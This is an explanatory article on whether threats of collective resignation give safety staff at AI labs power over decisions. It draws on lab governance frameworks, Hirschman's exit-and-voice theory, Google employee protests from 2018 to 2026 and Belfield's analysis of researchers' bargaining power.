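# Threats of collective resignation as a source of influence for safety staff at AI labs

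## Safety staff, their limited authority and the option of leaving together

A threat of collective resignation is a warning from a group of employees that they will all leave unless their employer changes a decision. People who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence are interested in it as a possible source of power for safety staff, the employees whose job is to find and reduce the risks of their company's AI models. Safety staff can advise and object, but they can rarely stop a decision. The theory is that acting together could give them that power, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and a company would need a long time to replace many of them.

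An AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that develops the most capable AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI unit). Capabilities staff make the models more powerful or run the systems that train them. Safety staff test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they design safeguards against such misuse. They also study whether the model behaves as its makers intended, a field known as alignment.

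### Who decides

Safety staff most want to influence whether a lab begins or continues a training run (the long computation that produces a model), releases the model, or signs a contract with a particular customer, such as a defence ministry.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a fairly explicit procedure for releases. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from leaders across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards for a model that may have dangerous abilities. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI's *Frontier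 Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet newer laws in California and the European Union, refers back to these rules.

A clause in the 2025 document lets leadership decide without the advisory group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". A release could go ahead even if every member refused to attend.

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more authority. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The board and a separate body of trustees must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. The officer also reviews major contracts, but only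 for consistency with the policy. Other safety staff have no vote, though at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously, with a promise of protection from retaliation.

Rules about training runs are newer and less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks), but the company was still writing the framework that would put this into practice. Staff do have some power to halt work in an emergency. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when a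 model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives them authority over the activity that set off the alarm, but others decide whether the company should be training such a model at all.

Managers at AI labs do sometimes slow down over safety, but they make that decision themselves and can reverse it when they like. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first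 in AI safety standoff*, 2026). At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

Management can also rewrite the rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The third major version, released in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declined to bind itself to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That may well be right, but a safety researcher who joined in 2023, relying on the earlier promise,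 was working under a weaker one by 2026, and the board had the formal power to approve the change. Management also decides whether a safety team exists at all. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

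### Inside influence, and where it runs out

Many people who fear what AI could do work at the labs anyway. Under the theory of inside influence, they reason that companies will build these systems regardless, that how they build them greatly affects the danger, and that people who care about the danger should therefore be there to shape the decisions. Amodei (2026) gives a chief executive's version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalling an early conclusion that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

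The theory of inside influence is easier for a chief executive to believe than for a researcher further down the organisation. The researcher's advice can change a decision when management has overlooked a problem or has not made up its mind. But if management understands the objection and would still rather release the model, because a competitor is about to release one or a large customer is waiting, another memo will not help. The theory therefore also needs a way for staff to make refusal damaging to the company.

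In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) uses labour economists' definition of bargaining power as the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree", together with the ability to avoid or absorb one's own costs if there is no agreement. Belfield starts from the premise that almost everyone who works in AI is an employee rather than an owner. Despite their unusually high salaries, AI researchers are therefore in the same position as other workers when they want something from management.

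### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for that position comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, petitioning or bargaining (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that leads a person to stay and argue when leaving would be easier.

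The interesting part of the book is about how exit and voice affect each other. Voice carries more weight when exit is possible. A manager can wait out a complaint from somebody who has nowhere else to go, but needs to answer the same complaint from somebody who could be gone by next month. The employee doesn't have to threaten to leave, as long as both of them know it's possible.

Yet exit that is too easy can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman noticed this on the Nigerian railways. When lorries began to compete for freight, the most dissatisfied shippers switched to the roads, and the railway lost the customers who would have complained most. The lost revenue did not push the railway to improve either, because the state covered its losses.

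Both parts of the railway example apply to AI labs. A safety researcher who dislikes a decision can often find similar work at another lab or a research institute, and each such departure leaves a workforce that objects a little less, an effect called selective attrition. As with the railway, the departure also does little harm to the lab if it can fill the post quickly or did not much want the work done.

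Loyalty keeps critics in place long enough to argue, and a warning from a committed employee who does not want to leave may impress management more than one from somebody who changes jobs every year. But if critics are too loyal, management stops believing that they will ever leave, and their warnings carry less weight. Hirschman's example was the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the in-house sceptics. This let both sides feel that the objections had been heard, and because the objections were now predictable, they were easy to discount. A safety review that leadership may overrule runs a similar risk if its members never resign over anything.

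### From petition to joint resignation

Employees can put pressure on a lab in several ways, which discussions often fail to distinguish. These actions differ in what the company loses and in what happens to the employee's job.

| Action | What the company loses | Does the employee keep the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | No work; possibly some public reputation | Normally yes |
| One-day walkout | A day's work, plus the embarrassment | Normally yes |
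| Strike | The strikers' work for as long as the dispute lasts | In principle yes, without pay, though the employer may hire replacements |
| Individual resignation | One person's work and knowledge, permanently | No |
| Threat of joint resignation | Nothing, if it gives way; many people at once, if it refuses and they go | Yes, unless the company refuses and the employee goes |

A petition, such as the letter that some 3,000 Google employees signed in 2018 against a Pentagon contract, is voice without any explicit threat of exit. It does the company almost no direct harm, but management learns from the signatures how many people object and who they are. A nervous executive may also read the list as an estimate of how many might leave, which gives the petition some of the influence of a resignation threat even though nobody has mentioned resigning.

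Walkouts and strikes work quite differently in bargaining, though they are easily confused. Belfield, for example, describes the Google walkout of November 2018, in which 20,000 employees and contractors took part, as a "one-day strike". Management knows when a one-day walkout will end and can wait it out, and at an AI lab a training run that is already under way will mostly continue without the researchers. The walkout hurts the company through publicity. An open-ended strike does more damage every day that the company holds out, and the company can get its whole workforce back by settling.

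Staff who threaten to resign together take some legal risk. American employers can dismiss most private-sector workers at will. Federal law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. Under a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, an employer may not fire people for striking for better terms, but it may permanently replace them. It is much less certain how far the protection extends to disputes over a military contract or the release of a model.

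A strike by safety staff would also withhold the testing and monitoring that they want the company to do more of. At a lab where leadership can approve a release without its safety advisers, a strike by those advisers might even remove an obstacle to release. In a research strike, employees stay in their jobs but refuse work that improves the company's models. This avoids the problem, but it puts pressure on the company only if capabilities staff join in or the safety staff do a fair amount of capabilities work themselves.

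Resigning alone is the simplest form of exit. It may draw attention to a problem, particularly if the person explains their reasons publicly, and it may prompt colleagues to consider leaving too. It is a weak negotiating move, however, because the company has already lost the employee and will not get them back by changing its mind.

Employees who threaten to resign together make their demand while they can still offer to stay, and the company can avoid losing any of them by agreeing. This combines voice with the possibility of exit, which Hirschman thought effective. If the staff end up leaving, they have failed to change the decision they were protesting, although management may take the next such threat more seriously. Even a successful threat has a drawback for the employees, because they have shown their employer which of them are prepared to leave.

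A chief executive who receives a letter from some of the lab's researchers threatening to resign together would have to judge what the company would lose, whether they would really leave, and whether they can act together. The company would lose more if the signatories run its largest training runs than if they belong to a team whose advice it was already inclined to ignore. Leaving would mean giving up pay, shares and unfinished work, and each signatory might prefer to stay and let the others take the risk.

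## What Google employees won and lost by protest, 2018 to 2026

Google employees have tried almost every kind of pressure short of a long strike. Because so many internal emails leaked, we can sometimes see what worried managers when they gave in. Few of the protesters were safety staff, and Google in 2018 was mainly an advertising company that also did a lot of AI research. But like safety staff, the protesters objected to something their employer was building, and managers had the formal right to ignore them.

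Hardly anyone at Google explicitly threatened to resign as a group. Thousands signed letters and a few people left, so the protests mostly show how well a petition's implied threat of resignation works.

| Episode | Demand | Who acted | Resignations | What Google conceded | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 (AI analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon) | Cancel the contract and stay out of military work | More than 4,600 signatories | About a dozen | Let the contract lapse; promised not to build AI for weapons | Google dropped the promise in February 2025 |
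| Project Dragonfly, 2018 (a censored search engine for China) | At first ethical review, later cancellation | About 1,400 signatories inside the company; later more than 700 in public | A handful, and one engineer's public red line | Ended the project | Yes, as far as is publicly known |
| Walkout over sexual harassment, November 2018 | Five changes, including an end to forced arbitration | About 20,000 people | None as part of the protest | Ended forced arbitration; refused most of the rest | Yes |
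| AI ethics council, spring 2019 | Remove one member | About 2,500 signatories | None | Dissolved the whole council | Yes |
| Timnit Gebru's departure, December 2020 | Explain the decision; later, reinstate Gebru | Nearly 2,700 signatories | Several over 14 months | An apology and new procedures | Gebru never returned |
| Classified Pentagon agreement, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | More than 600 signatories, later about 1,000 | A few over six months | Nothing | No concession to keep |

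### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, so that analysts could pick out targets faster. Google won part of the work in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that let Google block any press release. Many employees first heard about the contract in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March.

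By May nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. About a dozen were resigning. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and reported that those leaving had collected their reasons in a document circulated inside the company. The petition later passed 4,600 signatures, according to Firstpost. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

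Managers defended the Maven contract for about three months. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that it was worth only $9 million. She also debated it with Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who helped lead the opposition. They held the debate three times in one day so that employees around the world could watch, according to the New York Times report quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018). On 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). A week later Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

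The petitioners got less than they asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) pointed out, on the day Google announced the decision, that the company had made no commitment to refuse other military AI contracts. Still, Google gave up a contract that its managers wanted and wrote a rule against taking certain others.

A dozen resignations could put pressure on Google by making the other signatures on the petition look more alarming and by putting off recruits. The direct loss of labour can't have been why Google gave way over Maven, because its parent company, Alphabet, employed about 85,000 people at the time. Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project* quotes the petitioners' warning that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent". One person who was leaving told Gizmodo that they could no longer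 recommend Google in good faith, and had started to wonder why they were still there.

Some employees put pressure on Google without leaving. PBS News Hour mentioned both resignations and refusals to work on warfare technology. In the best-known refusal, nine engineers in the cloud division declined to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to bid for sensitive government work, and managers postponed it. The nine engineers probably had more direct effect on Google's military business than the people who resigned, because building the air gap was their job.

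Managers were also worried about the press, even before any employee objected. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a September 2017 email in which Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of the cloud business, told colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media" and that Google should be careful to protect its image. When Greene announced the end of the contract, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). This is the closest thing to a stated reason, but "backlash" could mean angry employees or bad headlines. The two would have been hard to separate, since many of the headlines came from leaked documents.

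Greene put the contract at $9 million, but another manager, Aileen Black, wrote in the leaked emails that Google would get $15 million over 18 months and that the budget would grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million would have been less than a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. But Black also tied Maven to a much larger opportunity, the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, and called the fast-tracked security certification that came with the project "priceless". Giving up the contract therefore lost Google little revenue directly, but it may have lost the company much more in later business.

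The main part of that business was JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew from the bidding in October 2018. Carpenter (2021), writing in Fortune, attributes the withdrawal to lobbying by thousands of employees. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit the AI Principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The engineers' refusal to build the air gap may have contributed to the lack of certifications. But Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google may not have given up much.

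Other companies' responses to protests in 2018 suggest that a contract's small size isn't enough to explain a concession. In June, Microsoft employees asked the company to drop a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants. Microsoft kept the contract, which was about the size of Google's share of Maven. Salesforce also kept a contract with the border agency after more than 650 employees objected. Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling face-recognition software to the police, but the company continued until the protests over George Floyd's murder two years later. Belfield lists the campaigns against the immigration contracts among those that were less clearly successful.

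The main difference seems to have been the scale of the opposition. About one in twenty Alphabet employees signed the Maven petition, while several hundred of Microsoft's roughly 131,000 employees signed the letter there. Management attitudes also differed. Bezos and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, both said publicly that technology companies should work with the American military, so their employees could expect a long campaign that would probably fail. Google's managers had for years encouraged staff to argue about products, and had no such position ready when the petition arrived.

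### Dragonfly and Fong-Jones's red line

In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a search app for China that would hide results about democracy, human rights and protest. Only a few hundred employees had known about it. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter asking for an ethical review process that included ordinary employees, and for enough information to decide whether they were willing to do the work. They didn't ask Google to cancel the project. Belfield quotes two of the organisers, who complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

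Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on search, resigned at the end of August and told reporters that about five people had left over the project. He then wrote to US senators describing what Google had built. His resignation came too late to win concessions from Google, but as a former employee he could give politicians details that current employees were afraid to repeat.

In late November, a group of employees published an open letter calling for Dragonfly's cancellation, which eventually had more than 700 signatures. Two days later Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had organised on several issues at Google, offered to match $100,000 in donations to a fund for colleagues who went on strike or resigned. Other employees pledged the $100,000 within hours. Fong-Jones also said that if executives launched Dragonfly by overriding the company's privacy and security reviewers, it would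 be time for employees to stop work or leave.

This was the closest anyone at Google came to threatening a joint resignation, and the threat was well designed. The condition was clear enough that everyone would know if Google broke it, and the fund reduced the cost of leaving. The threat also defended a power some employees already had, because Google products normally needed approval from privacy and security staff before launch. But nobody knew how many people would act. Fong-Jones had pledges of money but no list of employees who had promised to go, and the red line had not been tested when Fong-Jones left Google early in 2019.

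Google abandoned Dragonfly, its project to launch search in China. In December 2018 reporters learned that engineers were moving to other work and that the team had lost access to a source of Chinese search data after Google's privacy staff complained that nobody had consulted them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Congress that month that Google had no plans to launch search in China. In July 2019 another executive told the Senate that Google had terminated Dragonfly.

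Unlike Maven, the search app for China was potentially a very valuable business. In leaked remarks from July 2018, Ben Gomes, then head of search, told the team that China was arguably the most interesting market in the world and discussed launching within six to nine months. Google's decision to drop the project therefore can't be explained by how little money was at stake. But employees had plenty of help. Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to end the project, members of both parties attacked it, and human rights groups campaigned against it. The Chinese government had not approved the app either, and relations between the two countries were getting worse. The best evidence that employees influenced the outcome is the privacy staff's complaint, which mattered because of their role in the approval process rather than because anyone threatened to leave.

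### The walkout and the ethics council

The biggest protest was over Google's handling of sexual misconduct, not AI. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone system, $90 million when he left, even though it had found a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. A week later about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of offices around the world.

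The organisers had five demands. They wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which stops employees from taking a complaint to court, commit to equal pay, publish a report on harassment, and provide a safer way to report misconduct. The fifth demand was that the chief diversity officer report directly to Pichai and an employee representative join the board. Within a week Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and promised better reporting and investigation. It refused the board seat and the change to the diversity officer's position. After employees campaigned for several more months, Google ended forced arbitration for all disputes with its own staff in early 2019.

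Fear of losing staff may have played some part, since the 20,000 people who walked out were a large share of the workforce. But nobody had threatened to stay out for a second day, and the publicity was already doing damage. Pichai had also told staff that the company would support anyone who took part, which made the old rules hard to defend. The concession was fairly easy to make. Microsoft and Uber had already dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims, and Facebook did so the day after Google. The demands that Google refused would have given employees some control over later decisions, including those about AI.

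The arbitration change has lasted, partly because Congress in 2022 gave employees nationwide the right to take sexual harassment and assault claims to court, even if their contracts require arbitration. That part of the concession no longer depends on Google's management.

The ethics council was an easier target for protest. In March 2019 Google announced an outside panel of eight people to advise it on AI. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Her statements about transgender people and immigrants angered many employees, and about 2,500 signed a letter asking Google to remove her. One member had already withdrawn, and others were being asked why they had agreed to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

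No employee needed to resign, or even hint at resigning, for Google to close the council. The council had no customers or significant budget, and its purpose was to improve Google's reputation, so it became useless once it was damaging that reputation. Closing it also rid Google of outsiders who might have criticised its decisions, although employees had only asked for one member to be replaced.

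### What happened to the organisers

Less than three weeks after the council ended, two of the walkout's organisers told colleagues that Google was punishing them. Whittaker, who had also helped lead the campaign against the council, wrote that managers had said she could stay at Google only if she gave up her research on AI ethics and her role at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that a manager had told her she would be demoted, and that after she complained to human resources the company suggested she take medical leave, though she wasn't ill. Google denied retaliating against either of them. Employees held a sit-in on 1 May, but both organisers had left by the end of July.

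Google also made it harder for employees to find one another. In August 2019 it issued guidelines discouraging political arguments at work. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, later said that Google had shut down its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists because of what it learned from that protest (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The lists had been very important in 2018 because employees who wanted thousands of signatures in a few weeks had to reach people they had never met, using a system their employer owned.

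The dismissals began that November, when Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken data security rules. Days earlier, reporters had revealed that the company had hired a consulting firm known for helping companies resist unions. In December Google fired Kathryn Spiers, an engineer who had written a browser message reminding colleagues of their right to organise. A year later, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to act together, issued a complaint against Google over some of the firings. The company eventually settled with the former employees.

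Documents from that case describe Project Vivian, a campaign against unions that Google ran from late 2018 to early 2020. A company lawyer summed up its aim as persuading employees that "unions suck". The campaign began within weeks of the walkout, so Google was already preparing for the next protest.

These measures weakened protest by making it more dangerous to take part and by removing experienced people. By the end of 2019 Poulson, Fong-Jones, Whittaker, Stapleton and Laura Nolan had left. Some resigned in protest, and others were pushed out or left exhausted. The effect on the company was the same, and it clearly illustrates Hirschman's problem with exit, which is that the most determined critics leave first.

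Timnit Gebru's departure a year later is more directly relevant because she studied the harms of AI. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In November 2020 a vice-president told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google could not meet them, they could agree on a date for her to leave. Google rejected the conditions and told her on 2 December that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that Google fired her.

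An individual threat to leave is only useful if the employer would rather keep the person. Gebru's managers evidently didn't think the paper was worth the trouble it might cause, and her email let them end the argument and describe her departure as her own choice. She had not asked colleagues to join the threat, so managers could refuse without wondering who else would leave.

After Gebru's departure, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter of protest asking the company to explain itself and strengthen its commitment to research integrity. Her team asked for her return and a new reporting line. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, and the company later changed its procedures for certain departures and put an executive, Marian Croak, in charge of research on responsible AI. It did not bring Gebru back,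 and in February 2021 it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

Several people then resigned. David Baker, an engineering director with 16 years at Google, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left early in 2021. Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager and ran a group of several hundred researchers, left in April. He was the sort of senior scientist a lab would be sorry to lose. Two more members of the Ethical AI team followed in February 2022. But the resignations came one at a time over 14 months, and none of these employees is known to have offered to stay in return for a concession. If they had all written to Pichai together in December 2020, he would have faced a different decision, though perhaps not a very difficult one. By May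 2021 Google was planning to double the number of people working on responsible AI.

### From Maven to the classified agreement

The Maven concession began to weaken before the contract ran out. In a March 2019 email to staff, obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, confirmed that Google would not renew the contract. But he added that another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. A few months later, according to The Intercept (2019), employees complained that start-ups backed by Gradient Ventures, a Google investment fund, were selling drone analysis to the Army. They saw this as a way around Google's promise to vet such work.

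Google then went back to supplying the Pentagon. In 2021 it sought work under the programme that replaced JEDI, and it won a share of the resulting $9 billion cloud contract. It later supplied Gemini, its main AI model, to a military workforce of about 3 million, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement.

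No employee could prevent this, because the AI Principles were company policy, and the people who had written them under pressure in 2018 could rewrite them once the pressure was gone. Hassabis later told an interviewer that nothing about the principles had changed, because they had always been about weighing benefits against harms. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 text, which ruled out certain uses in advance. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, complains that a rule to weigh benefits against harms can't bind anyone.

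Early in 2026, the Pentagon was asking AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to keep Google from agreeing to the deal. He reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care if ten people who were very hard to replace did, or even one. The one he had in mind was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and drafted 25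 pages of contract terms for Dean to put to Pichai. Some senior colleagues indicated to Turner that they would take a stand if Dean did.

Dean and other Google researchers publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit by signing a legal brief. Whether Dean ever threatened to resign is unknown. Turner thinks not, because a threat from someone so important would have produced at least a few binding limits in the final contract, and it contained none. That inference is rather weak, because Dean could have objected strongly in private and lost. Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues, after Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade them to stay. Pichai's efforts suggest that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. No public evidence connects the departure with the Pentagon.

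The campaign may have affected the Pentagon's side of the negotiations. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the legal brief had added to their doubts. A company can therefore lose business for years after a successful protest, because customers worry that its employees might force it to back out again. This gives management a reason to show customers that it can resist the next protest.

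On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking Google to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports their argument that Google could not see what the military did with its models on secret networks, and so could not enforce any limits. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports that Google amended its contract the same day to let the Pentagon use its models on such networks. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions and must help to adjust safety filters on request.

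The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a company spokesperson calling the deal "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many employees had not heard about the letter or the contract because Google had announced neither the negotiations nor the result internally. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures.

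Almost everything that had favoured the employees in 2018 had become less favourable:

- **Numbers.** A thousand signatures was less than a quarter of the Maven total, and Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled. Perhaps one employee in two hundred signed.
- **The job market.** Beatrice Nolan's sources thought that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff, and that managers now hoped AI could replace some engineers.
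- **Publicity.** OpenAI had already taken much of the criticism for signing a similar agreement, and Google's deal attracted less attention even though some legal experts considered its terms weaker.
- **The price of refusing.** In 2018 Google gave up a contract worth $15 million and nobody punished it. In 2026 the classified work was an amendment to a $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), and Google had just seen the government try to cut a rival off from its customers.

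The last change was probably the most important. Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said employees' leverage has always been indirect, in that they point out a problem and make a project more trouble than it is worth. By that reasoning, the same protest achieves less when the company also expects serious consequences for refusing the project. Even a petition as large as Maven's might have failed in 2026.

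Google still kept some limits. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it told the government it lacked the resources. The withdrawal suggests that review procedures like those Google set up after Maven can still stop a project that is plainly about weapons. They are less useful against a general agreement to supply a model, because nobody at Google has to approve the individual uses.

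The people who left over the agreement, beginning with Turner, did so after Google had signed it. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, said in June that he was leaving and that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped work the day after the announcement by combining sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left the same month and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military AI was inadequate.

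Some of those who stayed turned to a union drive at DeepMind's London office. The drive's demands included the return of the 2018 weapons pledge. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

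## The argument before 2023 that scarce researchers can restrain their employers

In May 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, told the technology site ZDNet that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet" and refuse to work for companies whose aims they disagreed with. He said each researcher had a lot of power because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

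Hassabis was describing "soft influence" by individuals. A researcher who turns down a job makes it slightly harder for the company to hire, and the company may behave better in order to attract the next one. Belfield put the quotation at the head of the 2020 paper on activism in AI and built on it an argument about bargaining between employees and managers. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

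1. Few people have the skills to develop advanced AI.
2. A company that loses them needs a long time to replace them, and cannot carry on properly in the meantime.
3. They share norms about which uses of AI are harmful.
4. If their employer broke those norms, enough of them would leave to do it serious damage.
5. Managers therefore have to bargain with them.

The argument is about AI researchers in general, and in 2020 safety staff were a small minority of them. To restrain their employers, safety staff would have to be scarce themselves or persuade scarcer colleagues to join them.

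### Belfield's five factors

Belfield took five factors from a 2010 article by the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis on what gives workers power over management, and judged whether each favoured AI workers.

| Factor | Reasoning in 2020 | Did it favour employees? | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Online services need constant maintenance, and companies that sell to the public worry about its opinion | Yes | Little |
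| Structure of bargaining | Few employees belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet | No | Slight improvement if outside groups offered money or legal help |
| Technology of production | The work needs highly skilled people, and a skeleton crew could not keep it going | Yes | Slight decline if companies moved from research to applying what they had |
| Economic conditions | Demand for researchers exceeded supply | Yes | Uncertain |
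| Commitment to collective action | Several people had resigned publicly over ethics | Fairly strongly | Uncertain |

These are one author's judgements, and some apply much better to Google than to an AI lab. Millions of people use Google's search engine and email, which need engineers to keep them running, but most of those engineers are not the scarce researchers Hassabis had in mind. OpenAI had not yet started selling access to its models when the paper came out. Belfield also argues that companies cannot stockpile these services before a dispute, as a mine can stockpile coal. This is less true of AI models, because a lab can keep selling access to a trained model for some time after the people who trained it have left.

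The unfavourable score for the structure of bargaining deserves more weight than the paper gives it. A union has a membership list, a negotiator and often a strike fund. The well-paid researchers had no union, so although each could find another job fairly easily, they had no ready way to make a joint demand. Non-disclosure agreements made this worse because they could stop people from explaining their reasons even after leaving.

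Belfield left open whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand, which could make them easier to replace, and whether the community would stay united enough to act together.

### How scarce researchers were

Belfield cites two very different estimates of the talent pool. A 2019 report from Element AI, a Canadian company, put it at 22,400 to 36,500 people, and a 2017 report from the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, put it at 300,000. A count of people who publish research will be far lower than a count of everyone who applies it, and neither measures how many people a particular lab would struggle to replace. Salaries are better evidence of a shortage. The New York Times reported in 2018 that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, and that the best-known specialists earned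 millions.

People worried about AI risk disagreed about how much any one researcher mattered. *Anonymous advice* (Hilton, 2023), compiled for the career-guidance charity 80,000 Hours, collects replies from 11 experts on whether people who wanted to reduce the danger should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. The experts wrote before OpenAI released GPT-4. One described an "extreme concentration of talent", with the best researchers and engineers each responsible for a large amount of progress. Another pointed out that about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by one part in 6,000.

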